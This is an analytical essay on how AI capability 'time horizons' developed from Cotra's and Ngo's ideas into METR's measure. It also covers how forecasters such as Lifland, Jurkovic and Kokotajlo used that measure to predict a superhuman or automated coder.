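| Starting model | Its training compute | Physical compute, October 2026 | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms | Date of reaching 10³¹ |
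|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Early 2028 |
| PaLM, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Late 2027 |

On these figures, the largest runs are still 12 to 30 times too small to reach the median. They would have reached it already only if algorithms had improved about 4.5- to 5-fold every year. If algorithms had improved by 30 per cent a year, as Cotra and Davidson expected, the largest runs would be equivalent to less than 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms.

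The threefold rate is uncertain here because nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can measure how quickly the compute needed for one is falling. If the rate is right, developers have probably passed the lower part of Cotra's short-horizon distribution, and those values now look too low. But the upper half of the distribution is above 10³¹ FLOP, and the lack of transformative AI in 2026 is not evidence against that half.

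### Could the quantities still rise together?

The two earlier ideas could be linked to the measured horizon if, as Ngo argued, staying coherent over time is the main difficulty in long tasks. The same weakness would then limit both a system's t and its measured horizon. If only practice on long tasks could fix that weakness, developers would also need training problems with longer effective horizons. The AI Futures Project uses this reasoning to explain METR's results, suggesting that AI does badly on long tasks because it has mostly practised short ones, whereas people grow up with experience of both.

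METR's study of failures gives this some support. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs from a version of GPT-4 and 32 from OpenAI's later model o1. In 20 of the GPT-4 failures and 18 of the o1 failures, the model had repeated a failed action or abandoned the task too early. Most of the others were mistakes in planning or reasoning. Failures from repeated actions fell from 12 with GPT-4 to 2 with o1, which suggests that models had become better at changing their approach when an action failed. However, the samples were small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks.

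The shape of the success curve is harder to explain by coherence alone. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the simplest account, in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human work, so its success rate has a half-life. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter, and for Opus 4.5 on the older tasks it was less than a tenth. A half-life of 289 minutes would give Opus 4.5 a 94% chance of success on a 27-minute task, but its fitted chance is 80%. Something other than length seems to make many short tasks hard for it, though METR's fitting method may exaggerate the gap.

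Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, and compared this difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

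If coherence were the main difficulty at every length, a 30-minute task should be clearly harder than a 2-minute one. Coherence may matter only for longer tasks, or the human times may be misleading in this range. METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that the people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

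The case that t rises with the measured horizon is stronger than the case that effective horizon length does. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains other than software, although the horizons were very different. This suggests that t could grow at about the same rate as the software horizon.

Effective horizon length could fall while a measured time horizon rises. If developers found a reliable way to score each stage of a week-long project, where previously they could score only the final result, the effective horizon length of the training problem would fall. But the models would probably get better at week-long projects, so their measured horizon would rise.

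## What did later measurement and forecasting take from the earlier ideas?

METR credits Ngo with the idea of describing AI by human working time, and took the target for its main forecast, one month, from his scale. It took much less from Cotra. Her influence is clearer in later forecasting models, which still estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires.

### Timing people before 2025

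Researchers were already timing people on AI benchmarks in 2024, when METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a training script run faster. People had eight hours to get the best score they could on each problem. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is the forecast behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how AI might take over AI research. It gives median human scores on RE-Bench of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 0.6 when the model could make several attempts and keep the best. The model therefore did better than a typical person with two hours and slightly worse than one with eight.

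METR's time horizon partly uses the comparison in Ngo's definition, between an AI and human experts given a fixed amount of time. On RE-Bench tasks, an agent succeeds only if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. On METR's other tasks, it succeeds by giving a correct answer or reaching a target score, regardless of how long people took.

SWE-bench Verified, also from 2024, consists of real issues from open-source software projects. Annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, but nobody timed the work. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to these estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suspect that the estimates are too short for the easiest issues, which would make weaker models' horizons too short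 and overstate how fast horizons grew.

These benchmarks resemble Ngo's framework, but that is weak evidence that their designers drew on it, because anyone comparing AI with paid work has a reason to find out how long the work takes. In one case Ngo did the borrowing, using ARC's replication tests to state one of his predictions for 2025. The ARC team behind those tests later became METR.

### What METR cites, and for what

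Kwa and colleagues write that Ngo proposed using human time horizons to put AI capabilities in context, and that Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith discussed "similar concepts". In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues add that Carlsmith and Cotra related training compute to the effective horizon length of the tasks AI would need to do to transform the world.

That description is imprecise because Cotra's horizon is a property of a training problem, not of a task. Carlsmith's 2020 report is about how much computation it takes to match the human brain, which is relevant to a different term in Cotra's formula.

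A footnote in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the results, describes the measure as similar to t-AGI and names Cotra's report as an example of earlier work. Another footnote cites Ngo's post for examples of what AI could do if it managed much longer tasks.

The paper's reference list gives an access date of 21 March 2024 for Ngo's post, a year before the paper was published. Unless that date is a misprint, at least one of the researchers knew of the post by then. Cotra is among the people thanked for comments on a draft, which shows that she was in contact with METR but not that the measure came from her.

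METR adapted the mathematics from item response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams, rather than from the earlier ideas about horizon length. In the standard version, researchers use everyone's answers to estimate both how hard each question is and how able each person is. Kwa and colleagues replaced the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the human completion time. This lets them express an agent's ability as a length of time and calculate it without knowing how other agents did.

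Neither Ngo nor Cotra had anything like this curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* calls measuring progress by time horizons at a chosen success rate "novel", and that seems right. Ngo used human working time as his unit, but he compared AI with experts. METR introduced the success rate, which let it give every agent a time horizon.

### Cotra or Ngo?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits Cotra's report with introducing "concepts like 'time horizons'". The AI Futures Project calls her report the first discussion of horizons it knows of, but says in a footnote that its own definition "descends more closely" from Ngo's work. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human completion times from AI models' performance, cites Ngo for the idea of measuring AI in human time and says that METR put it into practice.

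The AI Futures Project's footnote fits the documents best. METR's paper credits Ngo with proposing the idea, uses his account of a 1-month AGI to justify its forecast, and describes Cotra's work only as related. Ngo's quantity is also much closer to METR's than Cotra's is, since Ngo and METR both describe a finished system by how long people need to do the same tasks.

Cotra's work is connected to METR's through Ngo, who cites her in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. But he cites her only on the resources needed to train AI for long tasks, which gave him a reason to expect those tasks to be hard for AI rather than a way to grade AI.

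Alexander's credit to Cotra is fair if he means that she made duration part of the discussion about AI timelines. It is misleading if "time horizons" means METR's measure, as it usually has since 2025. He confuses the two meanings when he tries to use METR's results to rule out one of Cotra's horizons.

METR's researchers cite Ngo's post, but they could have arrived at their measure from their own timings of humans and found the post afterwards. Their choice of one month as a threshold is better evidence of influence, because part of the paper's argument for it relies on Ngo.

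### Why METR chose a month

Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month. They count a month as 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, because people can't work 24 hours a day.

Their first reason comes from Ngo. They write that a 1-month AGI would necessarily outperform people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. Ngo does list these as 1-month tasks, but "necessarily" is too strong. His definition requires a system to outperform people on most tasks, not all of them, so a 1-month AGI could still be worse than people at founding startups.

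The second reason is that new employees often start to create value for a company after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon might likewise be able to learn how a particular company works, and then do jobs that depend on that knowledge. The paper cites a source that says onboarding takes anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, and adds that employees often become useful partway through. These claims are consistent with a month, but also with a week or half a year.

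METR's tasks need little background knowledge, so an agent could reach a one-month horizon on them without showing that it can learn a company's habits and priorities as an employee does.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend since 2019 and got a central date of mid-2029. The range ends in mid-2031 in one part of the paper and in mid-2030 in another. According to METR's announcement, using only the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 would make the date about two and a half years earlier.

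When growth is exponential, a rough threshold affects a forecast less than one might expect. In one of the paper's examples, which starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, doubling the doubling time delays one-month AI by 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon delays it by only 0.6 years. But reasonable thresholds differ by much more than a factor of two. A working year is 50 times as long as a working week, and at one doubling every seven months, AI would take about 3.3 years to get from one to the other.

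The success rate is a separate choice. If one-month AI had to succeed 80 per cent of the time, its horizon would have to grow about fivefold, which would take about another 16 months at the same rate.

### The horizon of a superhuman coder

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's results to forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The company would have to be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

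One of their methods starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extends it until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. They gave very different estimates of that horizon. Each range below is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value, and all times are working time.

| Forecaster and setting | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, for real work timed with the best people | 6 months | 1 week to 12 years |
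| Lifland, for METR's tasks and timings | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Jurkovic, for METR's tasks and timings | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |

Lifland's range is so wide, extending to 1,200 years, longer than any real coding project, because he had to convert from real work to METR's tasks. He thought an AI that could fairly consistently do six-month projects in a real company should be able to automate large coding projects. But METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback. The people METR timed were also not the best in the world, and they didn't know the code in advance, although Lifland expected this to matter less for long projects, where people have time to learn.

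To manage six months of real work, an AI might need a horizon much longer than six months on METR's tasks. Lifland's median estimates imply that it would need to be about 20 times as long. He also said that some of METR's scoring is less forgiving than real work, which could lower the requirement.

The people in METR's study had a 50% horizon of only about 90 minutes, so Jurkovic reasoned that AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once it had a similar horizon. He thought ten years was a sensible upper limit on the length of task a superhuman coder would have to do, and that AI could automate much of AI research with a one-month horizon and a little help from colleagues.

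Lifland and Jurkovic set the success rate at 80 per cent, which was also a guess. They thought slightly less than 50 per cent would be enough if AI systems were as well-rounded as human researchers, but that the uneven systems of 2025 might require more than 90 per cent. They chose 80 per cent partly because they expected future systems to be less uneven, and partly because METR already published 80 per cent horizons.

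The AI Futures Project acknowledged that little supports any of these numbers, and described METR's month as a "nice round number". It suggested that a better method would be to list all the skills people use in long projects, find what horizon indicates mastery of each, and work out how each would affect further progress, but it didn't know how to do any of this.

### Why growth might accelerate

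The AI Futures Project's argument for faster growth starts from how people handle long projects. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years, but one stage at a time, by writing the website, raising money, and hiring people. He needed skills specific to each stage and general ones, such as learning new skills and deciding which to use. Once an AI has the general skills, a longer project may require little that is new. On this view, an AI has to learn more to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, though both are increases of about five orders of magnitude.

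Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in 2023, in the discussion under Ngo's post. He later added there that his comment was holding up well and that METR's trend was "plausibly superexponential", meaning that each doubling may take less time than the one before.

Kwa and colleagues make a more mathematical argument from their point that an AGI could have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

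Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that this argument proves much. METR grades AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than people, and people also succeed less often at longer tasks. An AI far better than any person could therefore still have a finite horizon. Even if horizons eventually become infinite, the argument doesn't show that growth speeds up before AI can replace programmers.

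In their original model, Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last, and Jurkovic gave 40 per cent. If doublings shorten this way, the threshold matters much less. The table below starts from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, which was their median. It leaves out other parts of their model, such as AI speeding up its own development.

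| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Time with constant doublings | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 6 months | 12.0 | 54 months | 32 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | 45 months |

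If the horizon's doubling time is constant, requiring a horizon of 1,200 years instead of one month delays the forecast date by more than five years. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the delay is only about one year. In that case, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. With a 20 per cent reduction per doubling, this would happen after 22.5 months.

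METR's researchers avoided making a forecast based on accelerating growth. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of them explained that it would have been "too much speculation for an academic paper", since nobody could say whether growth speeds up by 10 or 20 per cent per doubling.

The data so far give little support to the argument from general skills. If longer tasks required fewer and fewer new skills, the curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to task difficulty should flatten towards the long end. It doesn't, but METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and the argument is mostly about much longer ones. The curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which might explain some of the fast growth in time horizons around 2024, since models would have crossed that range unusually quickly.

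Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a 10 per cent chance that growth would slow, with each doubling taking longer than the last. They suggested that this could happen if AI needed a lot of training on tasks of each new length. They don't cite Cotra for this, but she described the same problem in 2020 and treated it as a central assumption of her forecast rather than an unlikely scenario.

By November 2025, the 80% horizon had fallen behind the forecasters' extrapolation. Doubling every 4.5 months from March would have brought it to about 51 minutes, but of the two leading models METR had tested by then, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 32 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27. A forecast of the 50% horizon with the same doubling time would not have fallen behind. That horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by METR's estimate, to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, doubling roughly every four months.

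### Less reliance on horizons

Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation originally gave a median date of 2027 for both forecasters. A constant doubling time alone would have given late 2028 for Jurkovic's threshold and 2031 for Lifland's, so the 2027 dates depended on growth speeding up, either by itself or because AI was automating research.

In May 2025, Lifland revised the model after outside criticism, and his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months. The new version explicitly follows Davidson's takeoff model in assuming that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress. Lifland also made accelerating growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which added five months.

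Even then he put more weight on a second method, which starts from the date when AI roughly matches the best people on RE-Bench and adds time for each remaining difficulty, such as large codebases and poor feedback. He preferred to estimate these difficulties one by one rather than account for them all with a longer required horizon.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced this forecast in December 2025, has a structure closer to Cotra's. It estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to reach a milestone and when developers will have that much. Cotra based the requirement on the brain and on an assumed horizon in training. In the new model, the requirement comes from extending the relationship between effective compute and METR's measured time horizons up to a chosen threshold.

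The milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The horizon an AI would need to reach this milestone was still a personal judgement. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

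In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), the same forecasters wrote that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also reported strong disagreement about how much growth will accelerate, which can lead to "vastly different predictions".

They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

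The end point matters much less for uplift than for horizons. Their full model implies an uplift of 32 for an automated coder, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months to the forecast. But the starting point is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR believed its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a current uplift of 4 puts the automated coder 13 months away, and one of 1.04 puts it 44 months away.

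Horizons remain one of three methods in the model, along with uplift and the revenue of AI companies, and the forecasters still consider them easier to measure than uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the parameters for each without first calculating the result, but the forecasters concede in the update that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed. His guess about the required horizon is one of those parameters, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the guess is right.
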